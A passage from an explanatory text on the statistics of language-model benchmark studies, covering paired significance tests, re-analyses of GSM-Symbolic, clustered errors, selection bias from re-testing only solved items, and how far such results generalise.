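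The same comparison would tell us more about recall if the rewrites preserved the meaning. Suppose an open model's score dropped by 10 points on items that appear with their answers in its training data and by four points on the others. If rewriting made both groups harder by the same amount, the extra six points would be a direct estimate of the lost benefit of recall. The two groups might still differ, because the problems that people copy most often online tend to be famous. Testing a reference model that has seen neither group would show whether rewriting lowers scores more on famous problems even without recall.

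## Testing whether a drop exceeds chance

The explanations considered so far apply only if the drop is not due to chance. A model that solves 11 original problems but only 8 modified ones may have been unlucky on the modified ones. A significance test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

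### A paired test on 11 problems

Each modified item has its own original, so researchers can compare the two item by item. The exact McNemar test sets aside the items on which a model did equally well both times and counts the rest: *b* items lost (right on the original, wrong on the modified version) and *c* items gained (the reverse). If the modification made no difference, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. When *b* is larger than *c*,

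*p = 2 × P(c or fewer heads in b + c tosses)*

The formula doubles the probability because an equally lopsided result in the other direction would also have counted as a difference.

In Pellegrino and Mauro's study, Claude 4 lost three problems and gained none when the context was changed, so p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. When a distractor was also added, it lost nine and again gained none, so p = 2 × (1/2)⁹ = 0.004. The researchers' notes on each problem imply that the other two models gained none either.

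| | Lost with new context | p | Lost with new context and distractor | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 9 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.063 |

None of the context drops is close to statistically significant. But if a new context made a model lose five of its 11 problems and gain none, p would be 0.063, so the test would not detect even that drop.

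Pooled together, the models lost eight correct answers in the new context and gained none, which gives p = 0.008 if the losses are independent. They probably aren't, since three are on Car Sequencing and two on Secret Shopper, and a rewrite that obscures a rule affects every model at once. If we count problems instead of answers, five became harder for at least one model and none became easier, so p is 0.063 again.

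The table also contains six tests, and running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. Claude's p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.023 and remains significant, while GPT-4's rises from 0.031 to 0.16 and is no longer significant.

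The study's clearest effect therefore comes from the distractors, the modification whose equivalence to the original problems is most doubtful. The p-value of 0.004 makes chance an unlikely explanation for Claude's drop, but faulty rewrites could still explain it.

### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues used far more items, 5,000 in 50 sets of 100. They generated 50 versions of each of their 100 GSM8K templates by changing the names and numbers. Each template defines a range for every variable and conditions such as a whole-number answer. The researchers read ten versions of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

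They tested 25 models, using a prompt with eight worked examples and an instruction to think step by step. All but two used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. The table shows eight of the models. The standard deviation measures how much a model's accuracy varied across the 50 sets.

| | 100 originals (%) | Average of 50 modified sets (%) | Standard deviation | Drop (points) |
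|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 74.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama3-8b | 61.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 | −13.6 |

Accuracy was lower on the modified items for 22 of the 25 models. It stayed close to the original score when only the names changed, and fell further when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation.

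GSM-Symbolic also made the problems longer by adding clauses. One template asks for the price of a phone call that costs less per minute after the first ten minutes. A harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes, and the hardest also adds a discount on bills over $10. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 64.8% with one added clause and 44.8% with two, while o1-preview's hardly changed (92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0%). The paper concludes from these results and those of GSM-NoOp that language models match patterns instead of reasoning logically.

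In the full table of results, five base models have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the modified items as their instruction-tuned versions. For example, Gemma-7b and Gemma-7b-it scored 50% and 33% on the originals, but both have 25.6 ± 3.25 on the modified items. Two models that differ so much are very unlikely to match to the last decimal, so some results were probably entered twice. Llama3-8b's surprising gain of 13.6 points is also suspect, because its score on the modified items is identical to that of its instruction-tuned version, which scored 74% on the originals.

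### Why 5,000 modified items cannot make up for 100 originals

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the drops with a one-sample t-test, which compares the average accuracy on the 50 modified sets with a fixed number, here the accuracy on the originals. Phi-3.5-mini's average of 82.1% has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 3.38 ÷ √50, or about 0.5 points. Its score of 88% on the originals is 12 standard errors higher. By this test, nearly all the drops were significant.

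But 88% is not a fixed number. It is the result of one attempt at 100 questions, and a different 100 would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions as

*standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

For a model with 85% accuracy on 100 originals, this is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 100), or about 3.6 points. The standard error of the drop combines the errors on both sides:

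*standard error of drop = √(error on originals² + error on modified items²)*

Adding more versions of each template shrinks only the second part. The following figures are for a model that scores 85% on the original items and 80% on the modified ones, assuming all its answers are independent.

| Templates | Versions of each | Error on originals | Error on modified items | Error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
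| 100 | 1 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 500 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Adding more than about five versions per template barely improves precision. A study with 1,000 templates and one version of each would need 2,000 answers per model instead of 5,100 and would measure the drop twice as precisely.

Phi-3.5-mini's scores varied between sets about as much as we would expect, although Mirzadeh and colleagues also thought it remarkable that scores varied so much. The standard deviation was 3.4 points, which is about right for a model that answers 82 of 100 questions correctly on average and is not perfectly consistent. The highest and lowest of 50 random values typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which here is about 15 points (4.5 × 3.4), and the model's best set was about 15 points above its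 worst.

### A re-analysis of the published scores

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) tested the drops again, allowing for chance in both scores. They used Fisher's exact test to compare the share of right answers on 100 original items with the share on 5,000 modified items. The difference was significant for only four of the 25 models. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and an early version of Mistral-7b-instruct did worse on the modified items, and Llama3-8b did better. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are among the models whose scores may have been copied incorrectly.

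They also found that some modified items were probably harder. The template that Mirzadeh and colleagues used as their illustration is based on a problem with a total of 62 and an answer of 14. It draws a total between 100 and 500 and an answer between 85 and 200, so it cannot produce the original problem or one with numbers as small.

To estimate how much this matters, Ivanova and colleagues measured how well two models add numbers of different lengths, then calculated how often each would get all three operations in the template right. Phi-3.5-mini would do so 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original numbers. This difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. The calculation covers a single template.

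Mirzadeh and colleagues later replied that the numbers in the modified items stay within a range that models handle well. In Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the modified items. For a problem with three or four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, but the model's score fell by 7.9 points. Harder arithmetic probably explains some, but not most, of this model's drop.

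Testing each model separately ignores how many scores fell. Ivanova and colleagues therefore ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test across models. This test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the drops outweigh the gains. They used seven models, mainly the largest recent one from each family, because models from the same family are not independent. They then repeated the test with the smallest. The published scores give p = 0.047 for the larger models and 0.078 for the smaller ones. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that there is some, though weak, evidence of a general decline.

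Their re-analysis also explains most of another finding, that scores varied more as problems got longer. The variance of a score is largest when accuracy is 50%. For sets of 100 independent questions, a fall in accuracy from 82% to 45% should therefore raise the standard deviation from 3.8 to 5.0 points. Phi-3.5-mini's rose from 3.4 to 6.3, somewhat more than predicted, unless the sets of hardest problems contained fewer than 100 questions.

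### Clustering by template

Fisher's test treats all 5,100 answers as independent, but the 50 versions of a template resemble each other. A model that can solve one version can usually solve most of them. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. If each cluster has *m* items and the scores within a cluster have a correlation of *r*, the true standard error is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

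*√(1 + (m − 1) × r)*

Miller found that the clustered standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times the simple one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on translations of the same problem. If scores on versions of the same template are equally correlated, the clustered standard error with 50 versions per template is 3.8 times the simple one. The 5,000 modified items would then estimate a model's general accuracy about as precisely as 340 unrelated ones.

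The resemblance between items from the same template is useful, however, for measuring a drop. If the original and modified items share their templates, a template that is hard in every version lowers both scores equally, so its difficulty cancels out. Researchers can therefore calculate one difference per template. If a model solves an original and 40 of its 50 modified versions, the difference for that template is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With 100 templates, the drop is the average of the 100 differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √100. Miller recommends the same calculation for comparing two models on the same questions.

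Ivanova and colleagues could not do this because the answers to individual questions were not public, but the published standard deviations allow a rough substitute. The original set, like each modified set, contains one version of every template, so it can be treated as a 51st set. If it were no easier than the others, a model's score on it should lie within about two standard deviations of the model's average on the modified sets. Phi-3.5-mini's score is 1.7 standard deviations above its average, and Gemma2-9b's is 2.6 above. By this standard, eight of the 25 models did significantly worse on the modified items and one did significantly better, counting models with duplicated scores. The paired comparison finds about twice as many differences as Fisher's test in the same data.

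### Mixed models

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, went further and ran 20 of the 25 models again, which gave them every individual answer. They analysed the answers with a mixed model, a form of regression that allows for clusters. Their first model is

*log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × variant + uᵢ*

Here *variant* is 0 for an original item and 1 for a modified one, and *uᵢ* adjusts for the difficulty of template *i*, with positive values for easy templates and negative values for hard ones. The quantity of interest is *β₁*, the effect of modification after adjusting for template difficulty. For example, if *β₁* is −0.4, a model that solves a template 85% of the time in its original form would solve it 79% of the time in a modified form.

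Długosz and colleagues used a bootstrap to check how precisely they had estimated *β₁*. For each model, they repeated the following procedure 2,000 times: they drew 100 templates at random, allowing repeats and keeping all versions of each template together, and refitted the regression. If nearly all the resulting estimates have the same sign, the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

The difference between original and modified items was significant for eight of the 20 models. The researchers also compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and confirmed that those in the modified items tend to be larger. A second regression takes this into account:

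*log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × variant + β₂ × γ + uᵢ*

The new term *γ* is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in the question. For Maya's pencils (3 boxes of 8, with 6 given away), *γ* is log 3 + log 8 + log 6, or about 2.2. If every number were ten times as large, *γ* would be about 5.2. With this term included, the effect of modification was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

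Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models four other prompts. One reworded the worked examples and another divided each solution into "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two asked for a short Python program, which the researchers ran so that the model did no arithmetic itself. For five of the eight, the difference between original and modified items was not significant with any of the new prompts. For Phi-2, it remained significant with both prose prompts but with neither code prompt, which suggests the model had trouble calculating with larger numbers. For Gemma-2b, it remained significant with the reworded examples but not with the divided solutions. The researchers suggest that writing out the given quantities helped this small model keep track of them.

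They found only two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, whose drops seemed best explained by learned patterns. Their main conclusion is that the claim about language models in general was premature, because most of the drops could be due to chance and the rest seem to have several causes.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

Both re-analyses show that the evidence was weaker than it looked, but they do not rule out a drop in the other models, because a test can miss a real effect. A test's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. If a model has 85% accuracy on 100 originals and the standard error of the drop is 3.6 points, the observed drop must be at least seven points to be significant. The test would therefore miss a true drop of five points about 70% of the time. The true drop would have to be ten points for the test to have 80% power.

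Eight significant results out of 20 are more than chance would produce. If none of the models had a real difference, we would expect about one false alarm at the 5% level. The eight results are uncorrected for the number of tests, so any one of them could be a false alarm, but it is unlikely that all of them are. They are therefore good evidence that some models really did perform differently on the modified items, although eight of 20 is weak support for the claim that every model's performance falls.

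The same caution applies to the results that lost significance in the later analyses. Number size and modification are correlated in these data, so including both in one regression makes each estimate less certain, and an effect can lose significance without getting smaller. A new prompt might have reduced the drop only from six points to four, a trivial change even if only the larger drop was significant. To show that a prompt reduced the drop, researchers need to test the difference between the two drops directly. Llama-3-8B did much worse with the new prose prompts and often gave no answer, so a smaller difference between original and modified items under those prompts is weak evidence of what caused the first difference.

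The strongest argument for a real effect is that so many models' scores fell. If each of 25 models had been equally likely to do better or worse, 22 or more would have moved in the same direction only about once in 6,000 studies. That figure overstates the evidence, because models from the same family resemble each other and some scores appear twice. More importantly, all the models answered the same 100 original problems. If those happened to contain easy numbers, every model would do worse on the modified items, and testing more models would show the same drop. The shared drop is decent evidence that the modified items were harder for these models, but it doesn't show whether that was because the models could no longer rely on recall or because the numbers were larger.

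This evidence settles little about large models, because the 20 models that Długosz and colleagues tested have at most 27 billion parameters. They left out the four OpenAI models because of cost and access. In the original study, two of those four lost 3.3 points, one lost 0.1 and one gained 1.5. With only 100 original problems, these results are compatible with either no drop or a modest one.

Mirzadeh and colleagues have since replied that the dispute is partly about what reasoning is. Ivanova and colleagues treat each answer as having some probability of being correct. Mirzadeh and colleagues give the example of a student who can solve every primary-school problem but no high-school problem, and who therefore scores exactly 50% every time on a test with ten of each, without any randomness. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it whatever names it uses, so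 variation between versions is itself a sign of weak reasoning. They accept that their drops would not be significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions.

A model that solves a problem about Maya but fails the same problem about Tomasz is unreliable in a way that matters, even if its overall drop in score is not statistically significant. Showing this inconsistency does not require a comparison with the original items. But a claim that scores are lower on modified items, which can suggest contamination, must account for the possibility that an inconsistent model scored well on the originals by chance.

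### Repeated runs

According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing test results, a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Running every item several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts:

*variance = (variance between questions + variance within a question ÷ K) ÷ n*

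If solve probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, four runs halve the variance compared with one. Unlimited runs would remove only two thirds of the single-run variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Pairing and averaging over repeated runs work well together, because pairing removes some of the noise that averaging leaves. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that a paired comparison of two models had a standard error of about 4 points with one run each, and 1 to 2 points with averaging.

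Repeated runs or paraphrases of a question, however, do not increase the number of questions tested. If Pellegrino and Mauro had run each of their 11 problems ten times, they would have had 110 answers per version but still only 11 problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases, as Długosz and colleagues did with templates. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

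Pellegrino and Mauro avoided random variation by setting the temperature to 0. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. At temperature 0, a model that would answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time always gets it right, and one that would do so 40% of the time always gets it wrong. The answers are repeatable, but a small drop in the probability of a correct answer can turn success into failure. In Miller's example with evenly spread probabilities, the variance between questions triples, and more runs can't reduce it. Several runs at the normal temperature would have shown whether Claude's three losses with a new context were drops from certain success to certain failure or from a 60% chance of success to 40%.

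### Re-testing only the items a model solved

Modifying only the items that a model got right produces an apparent drop in accuracy even when the modification has no effect. Some studies do this because it looks efficient, since only those items can change from right to wrong.

Suppose a test has 100 items. The model has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 easy items and a 50% chance of solving each of 50 hard ones. On the first run it solves 45 easy items and 25 hard ones, or 70 in all. The researchers then give it those 70 items again, unchanged. On average, it will solve 90% of the 45 and 50% of the 25, which is 40.5 + 12.5 = 53. Its accuracy appears to fall from 100% to 76%.

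The reason is that some of the 25 hard items were lucky successes. In general, the share of solved items that a model solves again is

*average of p² ÷ average of p*

where *p* is the chance of solving each item. This equals 100% only if the model solves every item either always or never.

On the full set of 100 items, the model would average 70% in both runs. It would lose 17 of the items it had solved and gain 17 of the 30 it had failed. Because the losses and gains balance, a McNemar test would correctly show no significant difference. The researchers re-test only the solved items, so they count the losses but miss the gains.

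*Reveree*, the study of reverse-engineering challenges described earlier, scored its modified challenges this way. It attributes the fall from 100% entirely to the surface changes.

| Solved again (%) | picoCTF, renamed | picoCTF, paraphrased | NYU-CTF, renamed | NYU-CTF, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96 | 100 | 92 | 92 |
| Codex | 95 | 95 | 81 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 95 | 95 | 70 | 75 |

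To know how much of the drop is due to chance, we would need to re-run the models on the unmodified challenges, and *Reveree* reports no such re-run. The 100% score on the unmodified challenges comes from the run used to select them, and the paper lists the single attempt per challenge among its limitations. The samples are also small. GPT-5's scores of 70% and 75% imply about 20 challenges, of which it failed six after renaming and five after paraphrasing.

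Another experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of the missing baseline. The researchers gave Opus 4.7 a larger budget for 28 challenges it had failed, and it solved four. GPT-5 solved four of 38 after similar increases. If all these gains were luck, each model should also lose about four solved challenges on a plain re-run, since gains and losses balance when nothing has changed. Across both benchmarks, Opus lost only two or three after each modification, so luck could explain its entire drop. GPT-5 lost six or seven, slightly more than four. The larger budgets probably helped with some challenges, in which case luck explains less of these drops.

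The pattern across the two benchmarks also fits luck better than memorisation. Given only the problem descriptions, Opus reproduced 7.4% of picoCTF's secret answers in full, while no model reproduced any of NYU-CTF's. If scores fell because the models could no longer recall answers, they should have fallen mainly on picoCTF, but they fell mainly on NYU-CTF. NYU-CTF is much harder for these models, so more of their results there were probably lucky successes that they would not have repeated even on the original problems. Sensitivity to the names and wording could also contribute. *Reveree* concludes that real analysis and memorisation coexist, and bases its case for memorisation partly on the direct recall of answers, which the selection does not affect.

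Mirzadeh and colleagues make the same selection in their reply to their critics. They argue that a true reasoner that solves an original problem should solve every version with new names, and they show that Gemma2-9b does not. By the formula above, no model that is even slightly inconsistent could pass this test, whether or not it had seen the originals. The result is evidence that Gemma2-9b is unreliable. To show that it does better on the originals because it remembers them, they would also have to count the renamed problems it solved after failing the original.

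Researchers can avoid the error by modifying every item, including those the model failed. If that is impractical, they can use one run to choose the solved items and a separate run of the unmodified items to measure the baseline. In the example with 100 items, the baseline would be 76%, and a harmless modification would produce no drop.

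## Deciding how far the result extends

Even when chance can't explain a drop in performance, the result covers only the problems tested, the way they were rewritten and the models used. Researchers usually want to draw a broader conclusion. Pellegrino and Mauro, for example, tested three models on 11 problems and concluded that language models struggle to recognise when two different problems share a structure. Song and colleagues say research in the field often starts this way, with a simple test that reveals a failure, before larger studies check how general it is.

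A result can extend in five directions, and each needs its own sample:

| Extending the result to | Sample that would support it | Sample in the constraint-programming study |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems | Random draws from every type of problem the claim covers | The first ten in a library, plus Sudoku |
| Other rewrites of the same problem | Several rewrites of each problem, by people working independently | One rewrite of each kind |
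| Other models | Models from several developers, of different sizes and ages | Three models from three developers |
| Other languages and output formats | The same problems in each language and format | English descriptions, MiniZinc answers |
| Real use | Requests from people who need the answer, with the tools and retries they would have | Library descriptions, one attempt |

A large sample in one row doesn't make up for a small one in another. If we tested fifty more models on the same 11 problems, we would learn almost nothing about how models perform on a twelfth problem.

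### Other problems

Taking the first ten problems in a library prevents researchers from picking problems that suit their hypothesis, but a library's order isn't random. The first ten in CSPLib include some of the best-known problems, such as the Golomb ruler and the social golfers, and language models have probably seen more text about these than about most later entries. If performance drops on modified problems because models can no longer rely on recall, the drop should be smaller for obscure problems, where there is less to recall.

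The result also depends on the mix of problem types. Three of the 11 descriptions contain an explicit formula, and the three language models did far better on those:

| Correct constraint models | Original | New context | New context and distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 problems with a formula (9 attempts) | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 8 other problems (24 attempts) | 21 | 13 | 2 |

With the distractor, accuracy dropped by 11 points on the problems with a formula and by 79 points on the others. The overall drop of 61 points is the average of these two, weighted by the number of problems in each group. With the same two drops, the overall drop would be 45 points in a library where half the problems had a formula and 72 points in one where a tenth did. Both drops are rough estimates because the groups are small and were defined after the results were known.

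Stratified sampling avoids this dependence on an accidental mix. The researchers divide the problems into types before testing, draw at random within each type and report the drop for each. They then average the drops, weighting each type by its share of the population named in the claim. For constraint programming, the types could be satisfaction and optimisation problems, descriptions with and without a formula, and famous and obscure problems. A reader whose own problems have a different mix can recompute the average.

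*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tested whether models could work out a program's exit code, the number it returns when it finishes. The programs were written by people, translated from existing code by a language model, or generated at random by a tool called a fuzzer. Every model that averaged at least 45% on the human-written programs scored 13 to 40 points lower on the fuzzer's programs. On the translated programs, the three best models lost only 3 to 9 points. The result for human-written programs therefore does not extend to the fuzzer's programs, but the comparison cannot establish the reason, because the fuzzer's programs may simply be harder.

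### Other rewrites of the same problem

Since most of Pellegrino and Mauro's distractors state a goal or requirement, their result may reflect how two researchers write distractors as much as how language models handle them. If three people had each rewritten every problem without seeing the others' versions, the study could have reported a drop for each rewriter. Similar drops would suggest that the result extends to a fourth person's rewrites. Ten rewrites by one language model with one prompt are a weaker sample than ten independent rewrites, since they are likely to share the same habits.

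The choice of which rewrites to keep matters just as much, as *GSM-SEM* illustrates. It used language models to give school mathematics problems a new story while keeping the numbers, the calculation and the answer. For example, a plague that infects people might become a rumour that spreads. It rewrote 100 GSM8K problems, GSM-Symbolic's versions of the same problems, and versions from GSM-Plus, a set that includes paraphrases, distractors and changed arithmetic. It then tested 12 models, two of them at two reasoning settings, giving 14 entries in the results.

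All 14 models did worse on the new stories, and each drop was statistically significant in the paper's main results. But those results come from a filtered set of rewrites. Three older models first attempted every rewrite. The medium filter discarded rewrites that all three solved, unless their wording was moderately similar to the original's, and the strictest filter discarded every rewrite that all three solved. The table shows the average drop from the original GSM8K problems, in percentage points.

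| Starting problems | Before new stories | All new stories | Medium filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | – | 2.3 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 2.4 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 26.2 |
| GSM-Plus | 5.4 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 27.7 |

For a claim about new stories in general, the relevant drop on GSM8K is 2.3 points, which was significant for 11 of the 14 entries. The 12-point drop applies only to rewrites filtered to keep those that at least one of three older models got wrong. The researchers also conclude that new stories and other modifications compound each other. The unfiltered results for GSM-Plus don't support this, because the new stories left the drop about the same. The drop rose to 13.5 points only after the researchers filtered the new stories, and they did not filter the GSM-Plus problems used for comparison. Plain paraphrases, also unfiltered, lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on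 average, and the drop was not significant for any entry.

The researchers checked the difficulty of the rewrites less thoroughly than their validity. A program confirmed that each rewrite kept the original numbers, and annotators reviewed every rewrite for accuracy and coherence. They judged about 96% of the GSM8K rewrites accurate, and the researchers removed the rest. These checks did not measure difficulty, and the researchers' own error analysis lists several ways in which rewrites became harder, such as giving a percentage instead of an amount or mixing cents with dollars.

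One of their examples has a worse fault. In the easier version, a shopper has $1,100, spends all but $11, and buys four items at 25 cents each and the rest at $1 each, so she buys 1,088 of the $1 items. In the harder version, she "spent $1100" and has 1% of her money left. Taken literally, this means she bought 1,099 of the $1 items.

Because the rewrites keep the original answer, models can also still benefit from recalling it. One faulty rewrite changed a drink from four-sixths water to 60% water, which changed the correct answer to 13.4 litres. Llama 4 Maverick multiplied by two thirds, a fraction that doesn't appear in the rewrite, and gave the original answer of 14. The average drop can therefore include the effect of added difficulty while missing some of the benefit of recall.

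The researchers also tested two models on three benchmarks outside mathematics, rewritten with new stories. Accuracy fell by about five points on BIG-Bench Hard questions about sequences of events, hardly changed on average on the logic questions of LogicBench, and rose by about three points on NLR-BIRD, a recent test of describing tables in words. They suggest that the models had memorised more of BIG-Bench Hard, which is older and more popular. That is possible, but their sample rewrite for BIG-Bench Hard has no correct option. It asks when a restaurant serves happy hour and dinner. According to the text, the answer is 2pm to 10pm, but the answer key gives 2pm to 8pm.

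### Other models

The 14 entries in *GSM-SEM* come from four developers, so their drops amount to far fewer than 14 independent confirmations. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this kind of overlap by including a term for each model family in a mixed-effects model, so that versions from the same family aren't treated as independent observations.

Even models from one developer can behave very differently. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked 14 models to predict the output of short Python functions from CRUXEval, a public benchmark. For each of 684 functions, they compared the published input with ten new ones. They later repeated the test on the three strongest models with a longer prompt that told them to track data types and report errors.

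| Accuracy (%) | Published inputs | New inputs | Published inputs, longer prompt | New inputs, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.3 |

GPT-5.2 appeared brittle on the new inputs and Gemini 3 Pro appeared robust, so a study that tested only one of them would have given a misleading picture of leading models. The new inputs were probably not much harder than the originals, since the 11 open models lost only 1.1 points on average.

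With the longer prompt, GPT-5.2's drop vanished, but only because it now did badly on the published inputs too. It also scored about 76% when the researchers rearranged the code or renamed its variables. It reached 99% only with the published prompt, code and input together, which is what we would expect if its recall depended on the exact text. Spiess and colleagues found that in about 4% of cases the longer prompt made GPT-5.2 predict errors that did not occur, but they do not explain the rest of the fall.

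The study ran each model at its default settings, which can differ in how much a model reasons before it answers. That might be why the small GPT-5 Nano did better than GPT-5.2 on the new inputs. The result for GPT-5.2 therefore applies to its default settings and may not hold when the model reasons more.

Settings matter for open models as well, although their weights never change. When Długosz and colleagues re-ran GSM-Symbolic, Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 20.3 points instead of the published 11.6, and Phi-3-medium's dropped by 2.8 instead of 6.5.

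### Other languages and output formats

Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) made five versions each of 248 school mathematics problems in nine languages for *MGSM-Pro*. Changing only the names lowered the models' scores slightly. Changing the numbers and adding an irrelevant sentence lowered the five commercial models' scores by a median of 4.7 points in Chinese, 8.8 in English and 13.5 in Twi, a language of Ghana. The researchers conclude that models are less robust in languages with little text to train on.

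This conclusion depends on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or in log-odds. Models start with much lower accuracy in Twi, where the same added difficulty lowers accuracy by more percentage points. The table gives accuracy on the original and modified items, with the drop in log-odds in brackets.

| | English | Chinese | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 → 93.2 (1.27) | 93.5 → 93.5 (0) | 77.8 → 69.1 (0.45) |
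| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 → 90.4 (1.65) | 93.1 → 88.5 (0.56) | 52.8 → 36.2 (0.68) |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 → 79.6 (1.93) | 89.9 → 76.8 (0.99) | 41.9 → 28.4 (0.60) |

On the log-odds scale, all three models lost the most in English. They have probably seen the English originals most often, so they may have lost more there because they could no longer recall memorized answers. But log-odds estimates are imprecise near 100%, because a score of 98% here reflects only five wrong answers. Twi users still get the lowest accuracy on either scale.

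A regression can partly predict how accurate models will be in a language that nobody has tested. Enevoldsen and colleagues had native speakers translate 100 GSM-Symbolic templates and adapt the currencies and units, which gave them 15 languages in total, including the original English. From features such as a model's size and the amount of web text in a language, they predicted accuracy in a new language to within about six points, or about four after testing ten templates in it. The features explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. The method could therefore predict that Marathi will be harder than English, but not reliably which model will do unusually badly in it. An error of four to six points is also as large as many of the drops in accuracy that studies report on modified items, so a claim about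 a drop in Marathi needs modified items in Marathi. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) provides such items for Bangla by translating GSM-Plus and keeping each kind of modification, so that researchers can compare the drops in English and Bangla.

The format of the answer can matter more than the language of the question. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. They reasonably conclude that a multiple-choice score doesn't measure what a model could answer without the options.

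This drop doesn't measure memorisation or fragility. A model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 63%, so guessing alone could account for 12 of the 31 points. Ruling out wrong options would account for more. Some questions also stop making sense without the options. One asks for "the true statement" about a type of tooth, when many statements would be true.

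Their results also show why studies should report results for each benchmark before pooling them. Across all the questions, the two medical models had the largest drops, and the researchers suggest that such models rely more on the answer options. But on MedBullets, one of the three benchmarks, two general models had the largest drops, and the smaller medical model's drop was close to the average.

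*BioPulse-QA* (2026), in a neighbouring field, found that paraphrasing questions about drug labels, clinical trials and clinical guidelines had almost no overall effect. It scored four older models from 0 to 1 by how closely their answers matched a reference answer. In 12 comparisons, the score rose seven times, fell four times and stayed the same once, with an average change of less than 0.01. Spelling mistakes in the drug-label questions changed no model's score. These results are compatible with the other study's 31-point drop, because withholding the options removes useful information, while a paraphrase is meant to keep all of it. Someone who compared only the drops might think the newer models were more fragile.

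### Real use

Pellegrino and Mauro argue that distractors make their test more realistic, because real descriptions contain irrelevant details. That is true of real descriptions, but nobody has checked whether their irrelevant details resemble the distractors. A client who asks to "maximise" something, for example, probably wants it maximised. The study also allowed only one attempt, whereas a real user could answer questions, run the constraint model and send back the error message. The result could therefore underestimate performance in real use, but it could also overestimate it, since a library description is usually more complete than a client's first email.

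The best evidence comes from real requests. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) drew on 620 questions that physicians had asked in the course of their work, and removed clinical details from some to see how models cope with missing information. Even with realistic questions, a study that compares prompts needs a paired design, in which each prompt is tested on the same items. The researchers first ran their two prompts on largely different questions, then started again with 300 modified items per model, spread across datasets and kinds of modification, and used both prompts on every item.

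Real problems can also reintroduce contamination, because many of them are public. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) used a well-known collection of real bugs, rewrote the faulty code without changing its behavior, and checked whether the drop in performance was related to how familiar each model was with the original. The commercial models had five attempts at each repair and the open models had one, so comparing each model's results on the original and rewritten code is safer than comparing the two groups.

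### Why findings expire

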